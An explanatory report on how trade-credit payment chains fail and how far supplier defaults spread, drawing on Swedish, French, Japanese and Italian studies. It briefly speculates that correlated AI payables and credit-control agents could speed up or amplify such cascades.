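# How AI agents on both sides of contracts could amplify payment-chain failures

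## What is a payment chain, and how does one fail?

A payment chain is a series of firms in which each needs its customer's payment to pay its own supplier. Such chains exist because firms mostly sell to one another on credit. For example, a furniture maker receives steel tube in March with an invoice, a bill due in perhaps 30 or 60 days. Until the due date, the steel firm is lending the furniture maker the price of the tube, an arrangement economists call trade credit. The steel firm records the unpaid invoice as a receivable, and the furniture maker records it as a payable. If the furniture maker pays late, the steel firm may not have enough money to pay its own suppliers on time. A cascade is a payment failure that causes further failures at firms the original shock never touched.

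Companies have begun to hand parts of this work to AI agents. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps and can take actions, such as placing an order or releasing a payment. A payables agent works for the buyer, checking invoices and approving or making payments. A credit-control agent works for the seller. It sets credit limits, chases unpaid invoices and can stop deliveries. The question is whether shocks would spread faster or further along payment chains if agents ran procurement, scheduling and payables for both buyer and seller. There is no recorded cascade caused by such agents. Any answer has to combine measurements of firms with simulations of agents, and much of it remains inference.

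### How much firms lend one another

*The Macroeconomics of Trade Credit* (Bocola and Bornstein, 2022) describes suppliers as the main providers of short-term finance to firms in most countries. *Trade Credit and the Propagation of Corporate Failure* (Jacobson and von Schedvin, 2012) reports that payables to suppliers averaged about 15% of total assets in a sample of US firms and 13% among Swedish companies, while short-term bank borrowing averaged 7% and 5%. Both comparisons are old (the US payables figure comes from a 1995 study, and the Swedish data end in 2010). They also leave out credit that banks have promised but firms have not yet drawn. At one large Swedish bank, business customers had credit lines worth 15% of their assets and had used 6%. So trade credit was about as large as all the credit banks had agreed to lend, and at least twice what firms had borrowed from them.

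European suppliers report an average payment period of more than 60 days for these loans, according to Pozo, Freo and colleagues (2025) in *EU Payment Observatory*, and more than half of companies reported difficulties from late payment in 2024.

Kiyotaki and Moore (1997) argue in *Credit Chains*, the paper that started this line of research, that a steel firm may lend to a customer whom a bank turns away because the steel firm can withhold something the customer needs. A bank has no such hold over a small firm without collateral. An outsider who bought the receivable could not threaten to stop deliveries either, so in their model nobody will buy it, and the supplier must carry the risk that the customer defaults. Bocola and Bornstein also give suppliers this hold over customers, but let them exchange customers' bills for cash at a bank. Trade credit can then either dampen or amplify a downturn.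 It matters which model fits a given firm at a given time, because a supplier who can turn invoices into cash need not delay its own payments when a customer pays late.

### Illiquid or insolvent

A firm is illiquid if it cannot pay its debts when they are due, and insolvent if it owes more than it owns. A builder with a paid-off warehouse, several large receivables and an empty bank account is illiquid but not insolvent, and a short-term loan would solve its problem. A builder whose debts exceed its assets is insolvent even if it has enough in the bank to pay Friday's wages.

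A customer's failure to pay can leave a supplier illiquid or insolvent. If the payment is late, the supplier is short of cash for a time but takes no loss. If the customer goes bankrupt, the supplier loses the cash and also has to write off the debt. Jacobson and von Schedvin distinguish these two routes to failure in their Swedish data, and find that ample cash and good profits protect a supplier while heavy debt exposes it.

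Late payment alone is a poor indicator of a payer's financial health. Pozo and colleagues report that larger companies are less likely to pay on time. *Les délais de paiement se sont réduits en 2024* (Gonzalez, 2025) reports that more than half of large firms in France had average payment times above the legal limit of 60 days. Many of these buyers presumably had the money. Their smaller suppliers bore the cost, and Gonzalez estimates that late payment withheld €13 billion in cash from small and medium-sized firms. A payment chain can therefore start to fail even when every firm in it is solvent.

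### The clearing rule

Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, worked out what every member of a group of indebted firms ends up paying when some of them cannot pay in full. Each firm pays the smaller of what it owes and what it has, where what it has is its cash plus whatever its own debtors manage to pay:

pᵢ = min( Lᵢ , eᵢ + Σⱼ πⱼᵢ pⱼ )

Here pᵢ is what firm i pays, Lᵢ is the total it owes, eᵢ is its cash, and πⱼᵢ is the share of firm j's debts owed to i. The formula follows from ordinary bankruptcy principles. A firm cannot pay out more than it has, its owners get nothing until its creditors are paid in full, and a firm that falls short pays each creditor the same fraction of what it owes them.

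In a chain of four firms, A owes B 100, B owes C 90, and C owes D 80. B and C each hold 20 in cash. A should have had 100 but has 40.

| Firm | Cash | Receives | Owes | Pays | Leaves unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| C | 20 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

D gets its 80 on time and may never learn that anything happened. C has emptied its account to manage it.

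The shortfall shrinks along the chain because B and C have buffers, meaning cash, credit or slack that lets a firm pay its debts even when its customer has not paid. If A had paid in full, B would have started with 20, received 100, paid 90 and finished with 30, so it can lose 30 and still pay C in full. C's buffer is also 30 (20 plus 90 minus 80). Each firm absorbs 30 of the loss, so the shortfall goes from 60 to 30 to 0. The two buffers together exactly match A's shortfall, so if A had paid 30 instead of 40, D would have lost 10.

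At the end of the due date, B has no cash, still owes C 30 and has a claim of 60 on A. If A pays next month, B will have been illiquid for a few weeks but will end up 30 ahead. If A never pays, B is insolvent by 30. That day, neither B nor C can be sure whether B is illiquid or insolvent, and C has to decide whether to keep delivering.

Shortfalls grow when firms stop paying out all their cash. Suppose B and C each keep their 20 for wages. Each passes on only the 40 it receives, so the initial shortfall of 60 is followed by shortfalls of 50 at B and 40 at C. D, which lost nothing before, now loses half of what it is owed. The firms, debts and cash are the same as in the table, so the extra losses come only from B and C being less willing to pay.

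Formal bankruptcy is harsher. Suppliers are among the last creditors to be repaid, and Jacobson and von Schedvin cite an average recovery for them in Sweden of about 2%, with a median of zero. If B recovers 2 instead of 40 from A's bankruptcy, it has 22 to pay a debt of 90. If B then fails on the same terms, C has about 22 to pay the 80 it owes D. In *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks*, a survey of this literature, Jackson and Pernoud (2020) point out that clearing on its own only moves a loss around, whereas each bankruptcy adds costs, so the total loss can far exceed the first shock. In their two-bank example, one bank's investments fall by 1 and its creditor loses 0.5. A bankruptcy cost of 0.5 doubles the creditor's loss.

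Debts can also run in circles. If C sells to A, then what A can pay depends on what C pays, which depends on what B pays, which depends on what A pays. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists and gave a way to find it: assume every firm pays in full, identify those that can't, recompute the payments with those defaults, and repeat until no new firm defaults. Stachurski (2022), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, later proved that this set is unique except when no firm in the network has any cash. For example, suppose two firms with no cash owe each other 50. If the same 50 passed from one to the other and back, it would settle both debts. Without it, both firms default, and the clearing rule allows either outcome.

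### When creditors choose to wait

Under the clearing rule, firms make no decisions and pay out what they receive. Kiyotaki and Moore add decisions to the chain. In their example, a customer has ordered $100 of custom-made parts, and her supplier, who has no cash of his own, has ordered $100 of inputs from a third firm. But the customer has only $60, so the supplier delivers 60% of the parts and is left with the rest, which nobody else much wants.

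The supplier can sell the undelivered parts at half price for $20. Then he has $80 for the third firm, which sells its own 20 undelivered units for $10 and ends up with $90. The shortfall halves at each step, from $40 to $20 to $10, because every sale brings outside money into the chain. Or the supplier can keep the parts until the customer has the cash. That is usually better for both him and the customer (in the example, whenever a dollar in his own business returns less than two dollars). But then he has only $60 for the third firm, which faces the same choice and is likely to wait too. If every firm waits, the shortfall stays at $40 at every link. The supplier's decision to wait hurts the third firm, which had no say in it.

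Kiyotaki and Moore also solve a full version of their model, in which firms are short of cash and owe money to many others, some of them rich enough to absorb a loss. In one example, a shock worth 1% of firms' net worth cuts their final consumption by 1% without credit chains. With chains, the cut is about 1.7% if creditors sell off undelivered goods and about 2.8% if they wait. Longer chains amplify the shock more. They chose the numbers for illustration, not to estimate any economy, so the direction of the effect matters more than its size.

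Insurance against customers' defaults would remove the amplification in this model, but firms may sensibly refuse it because they would have to pay the premium up front, out of cash that earns more in the business. Holding a large reserve has the same drawback. Firms that act reasonably can therefore leave the chain as a whole with thin buffers. One firm's good luck also does not make up for another's bad luck, because a firm that is short of cash pays its suppliers less than it owes, but a firm with spare cash does not pay them more.

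Boissay (2006), in the European Central Bank working paper *Credit chains and the propagation of financial distress*, tried to estimate the size of the effect by fitting a model of this kind to US data for 1986 to 2004. In the simulations, a sound firm whose customers are in distress has a 4.1% to 12.8% chance of getting into difficulty itself, depending on the business cycle and the scenario. Defaults on trade debts cost at least 0.4% of GDP, and between 0.9% and 2.3% at the peak before the 2001 recession. That last range is wide because the estimate depends heavily on assumptions. Jacobson and von Schedvin used bankruptcy records rather than simulations, and found that customers' failures raise the risk of failure among suppliers.

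Trade credit can spread financial trouble, but it can also act as a buffer for the firm that receives it. Using Spanish data, García-Posada, Mayordomo and colleagues (2025) found in *Firms' recourse to trade credit and the relationship with bank credit* that firms with comfortable payment periods defaulted less on their bank loans. Firms with severe payment delays defaulted more, especially those with poor credit, probably because a firm that has fallen behind with its suppliers is often behind with its bank as well.

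### Many customers, many suppliers

Most firms have many customers and many suppliers, which can spread a loss so that each creditor takes only a small part. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) shows that spreading losses this way makes a network safer only when the shock is below a critical size. The paper models banks that all owe, and have lent, the same total. Each bank must meet outside obligations such as wages and taxes before it pays the other banks, and its spare liquidity is what it normally has left after those. The critical size is the combined spare liquidity of all the banks.

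Ten firms are enough to see it. Let each have 10 to spare, which makes 100 in all, and let each owe the others a total of 100. One firm then suffers a loss, first of 90 and then of 110. Working through the clearing rule gives the number of firms that default, counting the one that took the loss:

| Who owes whom | Loss of 90 | Loss of 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm owes one neighbour, in a ring | 8 | 10 |
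| Each firm owes all the others equally | 1 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five, with equal debts inside each group | 5 | 5 |

With a loss of 90 in the dense network, the stricken firm covers 10 itself and spreads the other 80 over nine creditors, who can each bear their share of just under 9. With a loss of 110, each creditor has to take just over 11, slightly more than it can bear, and all nine default. A loss about a fifth larger therefore raises the number of defaults from one to ten. The ring does badly in both cases, because the whole burden lands on one neighbour after another. The network split into separate groups does worse than the dense network when the loss is small, but better when it is large, because half the firms have no link to the stricken one. With the larger loss, however, the stricken firm's own workers and tax office go short by 60 in the split network, compared with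 10 in the dense one.

Trade credit differs from the model because firms vary enormously in size, some suppliers depend on two or three customers, and a trade creditor can stop deliveries, which a lending bank in the model cannot do. The threshold of 100 therefore should not be applied to any real supply chain. But there too, dense links probably help only while other firms have spare cash to draw on, which is the reason for the threshold.

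Acemoglu and colleagues add that many shocks at once can cross the threshold, as one big shock can. If many AI payables agents held back payment in the same week because they shared a model, a data feed or a rule, a supplier that could easily carry one late customer would face a dozen, and its customers' other suppliers would be in the same position. This is an inference from a model of banks, and whether it applies depends on the size of firms' buffers and on how alike the agents are.

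## How often does a customer's failure bring down its suppliers?

In an average year between 1992 and 2010, about 9% of Swedish companies had a customer go bankrupt, and the great majority of them survived. Jacobson and von Schedvin estimate that a customer's failure roughly doubled a supplier's own risk of bankruptcy, adding about 2 percentage points to an average of about 2% a year.

A failing firm can hurt its trading partners through three channels. Its suppliers lose the money it owed them (the credit-loss channel) and its future orders (the demand channel). Firms that bought from it lose a source of parts or materials (the input channel). Cash helps most with unpaid invoices. It can only delay the harm from lost orders or from losing a part that nobody else makes.

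### Claims on bankrupt customers

When a Swedish company goes bankrupt, a court-appointed trustee reports whom it owes and how much. Sweden's leading credit bureau collects these reports and records every supplier's claim above 5,000 kronor, about $700. Jacobson and von Schedvin combined the claims with the bankruptcy dates and annual accounts of Swedish companies, leaving out financial firms, utilities and the very smallest companies. Their data include the size of each claim from 1996 onward, but the identity of the failed customer only from 2007 onward. The figures here come from their 2012 working paper. The 2015 *Econometrica* version has the same main result but gives lost orders more weight.

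A bankrupt customer owed money to about eight suppliers on average, and the median was four. The average claim was only 2.2% of the supplier's assets but 38% of everything its customers owed it. From 2004 to 2010, suppliers lost about twice as much on bankrupt customers as Swedish banks lost on their loans to non-financial firms. Large suppliers lose customers to bankruptcy more often, presumably because they have more customers, but each failure costs them less relative to their size.

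To estimate what a customer's failure does to the supplier, Jacobson and von Schedvin fitted a standard curve that keeps every probability between 0 and 1:

P(firm i fails in year t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + η·Cᵢₜ + β·Zᵢ,ₜ₋₁)))

Cᵢₜ is 1 if a customer of firm i went bankrupt and 0 if none did. Zᵢ,ₜ₋₁ stands for the firm's debt, cash, profits, size and age a year earlier, and the model also allows for differences between industries and years. The coefficient η, which measures the effect of a customer's failure, is estimated at 0.906. This is equivalent to 1.8 percentage points of extra risk of failure, against an average of 2.1%.

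The effect grows with the size of the unpaid claim:

| Claim as a share of the supplier's assets | Added risk of bankruptcy that year | Increase over the average risk |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 0.9 points | 43% |
| 5% to 15% | 2.8 points | 133% |
| Above 15% | 4.1 points | 195% |

For a supplier that survived, Jacobson and von Schedvin counted customer failures within the calendar year. For a supplier that went bankrupt, they counted those in the eleven months before its bankruptcy, in the same month, and at any time afterwards. Including later failures is reasonable because customers often stop paying long before a court declares them bankrupt. But the longer window makes a bankrupt supplier more likely to have a failed customer counted, even if nothing spread. Over the whole period, 19% of bankrupt firms had a customer failure counted, compared with 8.5% of all firms. In 2007 to 2010,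 about three in ten of the failed customers counted for bankrupt suppliers failed after the supplier did, and some of them may have failed because they lost that supplier. If the share was the same in earlier years, leaving out these later failures would lower the 19% to about 13%.

However, the 1.8 points is the slope of the fitted curve at typical levels of risk, and going from no failed customer to one raises the risk by more. A coefficient of 0.906 multiplies the odds of bankruptcy by about 2.5, which would take a firm from 2% to nearly 5%. The raw figures are close to that: 4.9% of firms with a failed customer went bankrupt, against 2.0% of the others. A simpler model that compares each firm with itself in other years gives 1.9 points, so "about 2" is probably a fair summary.

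In an average year, about 85 of every 1,000 firms have a customer fail, and about 21 go bankrupt. If a customer's failure adds two percentage points to a supplier's bankruptcy risk, such failures cause about 1.7 of the 21 bankruptcies, or 8%. By this rough estimate, each bankruptcy causes fewer than 0.1 others among the firm's direct suppliers, so the effects of an ordinary failure die out almost at once. The published paper's summary does not include this calculation, but in the paper Jacobson and von Schedvin do call the mechanism a significant part of the overall bankruptcy rate.

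The estimate above relies on nineteen-year averages, so it understates the risk in a crisis. During the Swedish banking crisis of 1992 and 1993, the bankruptcy rate was about 5% a year and around 16% of firms had a customer fail. A third of all bankruptcies involved a failed customer. Each customer failure also added more risk for suppliers in downturns, possibly because bank credit was scarcer or demand was weaker.

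### Lost money or lost orders

A supplier and its customer may fail together because the same trouble hit both. For example, a rise in fuel prices could ruin both a haulier and the garage that services its trucks. Jacobson and von Schedvin addressed this by comparing only firms in the same industry, county and year, and the coefficient barely moved, from 0.906 to 0.900. This is fairly convincing evidence that broad shocks don't explain the result, but it is less convincing for shocks to one narrow trade or failures inside a corporate group. *Large-scale structure of a nation-wide production network* (2008), a study of Japanese firms, notes that parent companies, subsidiaries and sister firms also frequently trade with one another. When such a group collapses, the failures can look like contagion through unpaid invoices.

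Separating the effect of lost money from that of lost orders is harder, because a supplier loses both when a customer goes bankrupt. One way Jacobson and von Schedvin did this was to look at small customers. A customer with less than a tenth of the supplier's assets probably buys only a small part of its output, so losing its orders should hardly matter. Yet its failure still raised the supplier's risk by 1.0 percentage point, or 48%. The unpaid claims in these cases averaged 1.9% of the supplier's assets, compared with 2.5% for larger customers, so the supplier lost nearly as much money while losing few orders.

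In the smallest quarter of claims, the failed customer owed the supplier less than about 0.1% of the supplier's assets, so the write-off alone should do no damage. In most industries, such a failure added only 0.1 points to the supplier's own risk of failure. It added 0.6 points in industries where many firms report research spending, and where suppliers more often make specialised goods for particular customers. Lost orders are the natural explanation for the gap. The comparison doesn't show that lost orders are harmless in other industries, because a tiny claim often means a tiny customer, with few orders to lose.

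The working paper concludes from these tests that credit losses cause most of the damage. The published version's abstract attributes the effect to both credit losses and shrinking demand, without ranking them.

*Spreading the Misery*, by Kolay, Lemmon and Tashjian, puts more weight on the lost relationship with the customer. It separates bankrupt customers that had a sound business but too much debt from those with a failing business. Suppliers to the sound businesses, which were likely to reorganise and keep buying, lost little or nothing. Suppliers to the failing businesses had large falls in market value, which were linked to how costly the customer was to replace. In the following year, suppliers also had higher selling and administrative costs and thinner margins.

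The two results are probably compatible. Publicly traded suppliers usually have some access to finance, so they can write off an unpaid invoice and then look for other customers. Most Swedish companies are small, and an unpaid invoice can put them out of business before they notice the lost orders. A lasting cut in orders should therefore matter more to large suppliers and a sudden payment failure more to small ones, but neither study tested this directly.

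### Following the chain further, in Japan and Italy

The Swedish records cover only one link at a time, from a failed customer to its supplier. Hazama and Uesugi (2017), in *Measuring the Systemic Risk in Interfirm Transaction Networks*, followed whole chains. They pooled the 2008 to 2011 accounts of 282,972 Japanese firms with about 2.7 million trading links and applied the clearing rule to them. The data included who traded with whom and each firm's total receivables and payables, but not what one firm owed another. They estimated those debts by spreading the totals over the known links as evenly as possible.

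Some firms could not pay their suppliers even if all their own customers paid in full. Hazama and Uesugi called these the first-stage defaulters, and then counted the firms that failed only because a customer had. They ran everything five times, each time with a different idea of what a firm can lay its hands on at short notice:

| Resources a firm can use | First-stage defaulters | Later defaulters, as a share of first-stage ones | Same, by sales |
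|---|---|---|---|
| Sales profit | 57,490 | 4.8% | 8.7% |
| Operating profit | 103,569 | 8.8% | 26.7% |
| Cash and deposits | 27,073 | 5.0% | 17.5% |
| Sales profit and cash | 39,277 | 3.4% | 7.1% |
| Operating profit and cash | 28,663 | 3.0% | 6.8% |

The defaults fade quickly, and no run goes beyond nine stages. By number of firms, the later defaults are in the same range as the rough 8% from Sweden. By sales they are larger, because the firms that customers bring down are on average bigger than the ones that fail first. Most of the later defaulters were healthy before the customer failed. In every version, they ran short mainly because their customers failed to pay, rather than because of their own trading position.

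The simulation starts with far too many defaults. Between 10% and 37% of the firms default in the first stage, but only about 3% of them actually went bankrupt during the four years. The simulated firms cannot borrow or ask a supplier to wait, as real firms do. The proportions are therefore more useful than the counts. The clearing rule also assumes that defaulters pay out their money, and the proportions would be higher if courts froze it instead.

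Hazama and Uesugi then checked the predictions against actual bankruptcies. Firms that the simulation predicted a customer would bring down were 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points more likely to go bankrupt than firms it marked as safe, after controlling for size, age and profits. This held in four of the five versions of the simulation, all but the one that counted only cash and deposits. The added risk was generally smaller for firms with good access to outside finance and for firms that traded with them, though two versions did not fit this pattern. The victims also tended to be near the firms that brought them down, so a cascade that was modest nationally could still do serious local damage.

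Italian data give less support for contagion from customers to suppliers. *Many-to-one contagion of economic growth rate across trade credit network of firms* (Golo, Kelman and colleagues, 2015) used invoices that firms had presented to a large bank in 2007 to test whether sales growth, rather than default, passes from customers to a supplier. If it does, a supplier whose customers together bought 10% less in 2008 should have seen its own sales drop by about 10%. The test required suppliers whose recorded invoices matched their total sales, and only 671 of 132,710 firms qualified.

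Across those 671 suppliers they found little or no correlation. Sales fell at nearly all customers and suppliers at once in 2008, which obscured any effect of one firm on another. When they looked at a single branch of manufacturing and combined two years of growth, they did find a correlation. It was about 0.7 for large suppliers with top credit ratings, about 0.4 for those with middling ratings, and weak for the lowest-rated ones. If contagion worked through financial weakness, the correlation should be strongest among the lowest-rated suppliers, because an unpaid invoice would hurt them most. Lost orders explain the pattern better. Dividing 671 suppliers by industry, rating and size also leaves small groups, in which a high correlation can arise by chance.

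Golo and colleagues assume that a customer in trouble cuts its orders from all suppliers equally, though they doubt this themselves. If a customer instead dropped one supplier and protected another, the prediction would fail even though the dropped supplier was badly hurt. Their result is therefore weak evidence against contagion of any kind, and it is not direct evidence about bankruptcy. Another study of Italian bank records, by Berloco and colleagues (2021), points toward contagion. According to *Beyond Invoice Volumes* (2026), which reviews this literature, Berloco and colleagues' model correctly predicted substantially more bankruptcies once it included spillovers through trade credit as well as firms' own accounts. Better prediction would be useful to lenders, but it does not prove that one firm's failure caused another's.

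### When trouble runs from supplier to customer

Financial trouble can also spread from suppliers down to customers. *Credit Market Disruptions and Liquidity Spillover Effects in the Supply Chain* (Costello, 2020) finds that suppliers whose bank financing had shrunk sharply passed the squeeze on to their customers by offering less trade credit and selling less. Customers then have to pay sooner or get less than they ordered, even when no one defaults.

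Spanish records suggest that such indirect effects can be about as large as the direct ones. *Production and Financial Networks in Interplay* combines data on all transactions between Spanish firms with data on their bank loans during the 2008–09 crisis. Firms suffered about as much when a trading partner's bank cut lending as when their own did, and whether the partner was a supplier or a customer made little difference. This result is much stronger than the Swedish and Japanese ones, but it covers broader harm than bankruptcy, since output and sales can fall at many firms that never come close to failing.

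The input channel doesn't depend on credit. If the only maker of a valve burns down, its customers stop production however much cash they have. To isolate this effect, economists have looked for disruptions unrelated to firms' finances, and natural disasters are the best available. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, followed listed US firms whose suppliers were in places struck by major disasters. The customers' sales growth dropped by 2 to 3 percentage points, and the drop was largest when the supplier made specialised inputs. The damage then spread to the customers' other suppliers, whose own plants were untouched, because a factory that lacks one part stops buying the rest.

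Carvalho, Nirei, Saito and colleagues (2021) found in *Supply Chain Disruptions* that the 2011 earthquake in eastern Japan disrupted the suppliers and customers of firms in the disaster area, and then their suppliers and customers in turn. They estimate that this disruption lowered Japan's economic growth in the following year by 0.47 percentage points. The disaster also caused some firms to fail through unpaid bills. Hazama and Uesugi cite a credit bureau's count of about 150 firms that went bankrupt because of a customer's bankruptcy or financial distress.

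Failures can therefore spread to both suppliers and customers. *Combined climate stress testing of supply-chain networks and the financial system* (2025) describes an invented economy of five firms in which one closes because of carbon costs. Two of its buyers lose an input and its supplier loses a customer. All three default, leaving only one firm. The example is an illustration, not a measurement, but counting only unpaid invoices would miss the two buyers' defaults.

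### Defaults and the depth of a recession

*Trade Credit Default* (Mateos-Planas and Seccia, 2026) uses a model of the United States economy to simulate a financial shock chosen to resemble the recession that followed the 2008 crisis. The cumulative loss of output is about 80% larger when firms can default on trade credit from their suppliers than when they cannot.

In the model behind this result, firms order inputs at the start of each period and pay for them at the end, after finding out how productive they have been. A firm that has done badly can close, or it can keep paying its bank but not its suppliers, which lowers its output for some time afterwards. The option not to pay suppliers works like insurance. Firms that have it buy more inputs and keep less cash in reserve, and the economy produces more in normal times. The result reflects this insurance effect, so it does not measure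 cascades.

In a recession, the same insurance first softens the downturn, because weak firms stay open and keep buying. But the remaining firms are then less productive and have little cash in reserve, so they order less, more of them close later, and the recovery is slower. This insurance accounts for nearly all the amplification. The effect resembles Kiyotaki and Moore's point about thin buffers.

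Suppliers also charge more to cover the customers who won't pay. Mateos-Planas and Seccia call this the input-pricing channel, and on balance it makes the simulated recession milder. Losses from unpaid bills jump when the shock hits, which pushes prices up, but losses soon fall below normal because many of the weakest customers have closed.

The model has a single representative supplier, so no supplier can fail and take its own suppliers with it, although Mateos-Planas and Seccia argue that their pricing channel captures similar spillovers. Their estimate that about 7% of receivables go unpaid also calls for caution. It is based on what US companies in a large financial database set aside for doubtful invoices between 1980 and 2016, which is not always what they lost. Still, the result that defaults can deepen a recession without a chain of bankruptcies matters for any system that makes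 it easier to pay suppliers late.

### How fast does it spread?

Most of these studies use yearly data, so they measure how far trouble spreads much better than how quickly. Barrot and Sauvagnat use quarterly sales, which show timing better, but they study missing inputs rather than missing payments. Hazama and Uesugi call the spread in their simulation "instantaneous", meaning that all the links settle together, so a stage is a step in the calculation rather than a period of time.

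The closest available measure of timing is the monthly data that Jacobson and von Schedvin report for 2007 to 2010. Among bankrupt suppliers with a failed customer, 69% had the customer fail in the same month or in the eleven months before. For 18%, the customer failed in the six months after the supplier's bankruptcy, and for 12%, later still. These are the dates on which a court acted. The records don't show when the customer stopped paying, which may have been weeks or a year earlier, so a supplier can be recorded as failing before the customer that ruined it.

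Payment terms give a rough idea of how fast failures could spread. In Japan, ordinary invoices fall due after 28 days on average, and bills, a more formal kind of trade debt, after 88. If a default passed one link at each due date, the nine stages of the longest simulated chain would take about seven and a half months on invoices and nearly two years on bills. Real firms have invoices falling due every week, so a failure could move faster. Some rules also speed up failures. A Japanese firm that fails to honour its bills twice within three months loses access to all the country's banks, which is practically the same as bankruptcy.

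*Beyond Invoice Volumes*, a newer paper, maps due dates in more detail and examines how small firms' obligations bunch together in time. It has no data on defaults, so it can identify risky weeks but can't show whether any firms defaulted in them.

Yearly accounts don't show how quickly suppliers react to a missed payment, which is where AI agents would matter most. Agents on both sides would not by themselves change a contract's 28-day payment term, but they might shorten the grace period, the time a supplier waits after a missed due date before it stops deliveries or demands cash in advance. A nine-stage cascade on ordinary invoices already fits inside a single year of accounts, so the yearly figures could look much the same even if credit-control agents cut the wait to a day.

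## What keeps most late payments from spreading today?

In an average quarter between 1998 and 2003, nearly one French firm in five failed to pay at least one supplier's bill in full and on time, and very few of those firms were bankrupt. Boissay and Gropp (2007), in *Trade Credit Defaults and Liquidity Provision by Firms*, took these figures from a French central bank register that covers trade bills, a formal kind of invoice that suppliers collect through the banks. When a customer misses a bill, its bank has four working days to report the amount, the supplier's name and the reason.

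| Reason for not paying | Share of firms per quarter | Share of the unpaid money |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer disputed the bill or the goods | 16.2% | 64% |
| The buyer was temporarily out of cash | 2.1% | 29% |
| The buyer forgot or ignored the bill | 1.0% | 2% |
| The buyer was bankrupt or in liquidation | 0.4% | 5% |

Most missed due dates resulted from disputes. Even among buyers in financial trouble, those temporarily short of cash outnumbered the bankrupt by more than five to one, so a supplier who assumed that a late customer was going bankrupt would usually have been wrong.

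### Where a missed payment stops

Boissay and Gropp then asked whether a firm whose customers don't pay runs out of cash to pay its own suppliers. They followed about 121,000 firms, leaving out the very smallest.

Late payments usually don't spread. In the raw data, 97.3% of small firms (assets under €5 million) that a customer had left unpaid had no cash default of their own in the same quarter, compared with 97.5% of other small firms. After adjusting for industry, region, size, cash, debt and credit score, Boissay and Gropp estimate that a missed payment raised the typical small firm's risk of a cash default in the next quarter from 1.10% to 1.28%. For the typical firm with little cash, the risk rose from 2.08% to 2.44%. Large firms and firms with plenty of cash showed no reliable increase.

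They also estimate that small firms passed on 19.4% of what customers failed to pay them, and up to 28.3% if the shortfall was unexpected. (They treat disputes as expected, since a firm presumably knows when it has delivered poor goods.) At the 19.4% rate, a small firm that misses out on €100 absorbs €80.60 itself, for example by using its cash or cutting its stocks, and leaves its suppliers €19.40 short. Most of that shortfall falls on larger firms, which pay their own suppliers anyway. The rest falls on other small firms, which again pass on about a fifth. In the end, other small firms absorb €2.80 and larger ones €16.60.

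The 19.4% is probably too high for an average small firm. It is the coefficient of a Tobit model, a method for data with many zeros, and it describes firms already close to defaulting. Only 2.5% of small firms had a cash default in any one quarter. However, the register omits extra time suppliers granted in advance and ordinary invoices buyers paid late by bank transfer.

Large firms (those with assets over €15 million) were owed 68% of the missed payments but caused only 15% of the cash defaults by value. Small firms were owed 18% and caused 69%. The published version, *Payment Defaults and Interfirm Liquidity Provision* (Boissay and Gropp, 2013), also concludes that the chain of defaults stops at firms that can borrow. Boissay and Gropp argue that this limits the amplification Kiyotaki and Moore described, because a firm with access to outside money ends up carrying the shortfall. By their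 rough calculation, late payment dampens a shock as long as firms forced to sell assets quickly lose no more than about 20% of the assets' value. In Kiyotaki and Moore's example the loss was half, so chains that deal in custom-made goods could still amplify a shock.

### The Panaxia fraud

A badly run firm may annoy its customers so much that they don't pay, and also fail to keep enough cash to pay its suppliers. Boissay and Gropp tried to control for this by including each firm's earlier experience of missed payments, and the effect remained. A crime in Sweden provided a cleaner test.

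Panaxia collected cash takings, mostly from shops, and had to credit them to the shops' bank accounts within two days. In 2010 it began holding the money longer to fund its own losses. The average delay reached five days by the end of that year, and some clients were waiting ten to twelve days for their money before Panaxia went bankrupt in September 2012. *Curbing Shocks to Corporate Liquidity* (Amberg, Jacobson and colleagues, 2020) compared 610 of the clients with similar firms in the same industries. The clients' cash shortage had nothing to do with their own trade, so differences that appeared between the two groups after 2009 are probably reactions to it. When Panaxia failed, it owed the average client 7.9% of the client's assets. Some clients later got their money back from banks or a franchise owner, but 494 took a loss, which averaged 4.3% of assets.

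By 2012 the clients owed their suppliers 2.8 percentage points of assets more than the comparison firms did, and their own customers owed them 1.0 point less. Together these changes gave them cash worth about 3.9 points. In an earlier version of the paper with almost the same sample (Amberg and colleagues, 2016), their cash holdings were down by 2.9 points in 2011 and 2.2 points in 2012. Trading partners therefore supplied about as much emergency money as the firms' own reserves did, since the difference between the two is not statistically significant.

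Clients with high credit ratings borrowed from banks rather than from their suppliers. Weaker firms used both cash and supplier credit, and Amberg and colleagues suggest that they were saving cash for wages and taxes, which can't wait. Bigger losses led to more supplier credit. In the 2016 version, each extra krona lost went with about 0.2 kronor more owed to suppliers. That estimate is imprecise, but it is close to the French one, which came from a quite different method.

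Some of the extra credit was late payment. Suppliers filed more applications for official payment orders against Panaxia's clients than against the comparison firms, which Swedish suppliers normally do only when a bill is at least several weeks overdue. They later withdrew most of the additional applications, which suggests that the two sides reached an agreement. Four of the 466 clients that received no compensation went bankrupt in the last quarter of 2012. That rate, 0.9%, is about twice the rate in Swedish retailing, though four cases are too few for a firm comparison.

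### Why a supplier waits

Cuñat (2006), in *Trade credit*, explains why a supplier might rescue a customer that a bank would let fail. The supplier can pressure the customer by withholding deliveries, as Kiyotaki and Moore described, and it loses future business if the customer fails. So it acts as a lender of last resort, as a central bank does for banks.

Customers pay for this insurance in advance. A common offer is a 2% discount for paying within 10 days, with the full price due after 30. On a $100 bill, a buyer who skips the discount pays $2 to keep $98 for another 20 days, which is an interest rate of about 37% a year before compounding. Cuñat, who tests his account on UK firms, argues that part of this high rate covers the risk of default and part is a premium for help in a crisis.

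The supplier's choice after a missed due date comes down to simple arithmetic. Waiting is better if

q × (D + V) − c > L

where D is the overdue debt, V is the profit the supplier expects from future trade, and q is the chance that the customer recovers if it gets more time. The cost of waiting, c, includes any further deliveries that may go unpaid. L is what the supplier would collect by pressing now. Suppose the debt is 100, future trade is worth 50, waiting costs 5, and pressing now would force a bankruptcy that returns 36, the average for France that Boissay and Gropp cite. Then the supplier should wait if the customer has a better than 27% chance of recovering. If the customer were easy to replace, so that future trade was worth nothing extra, the chance would have to be above 41%.

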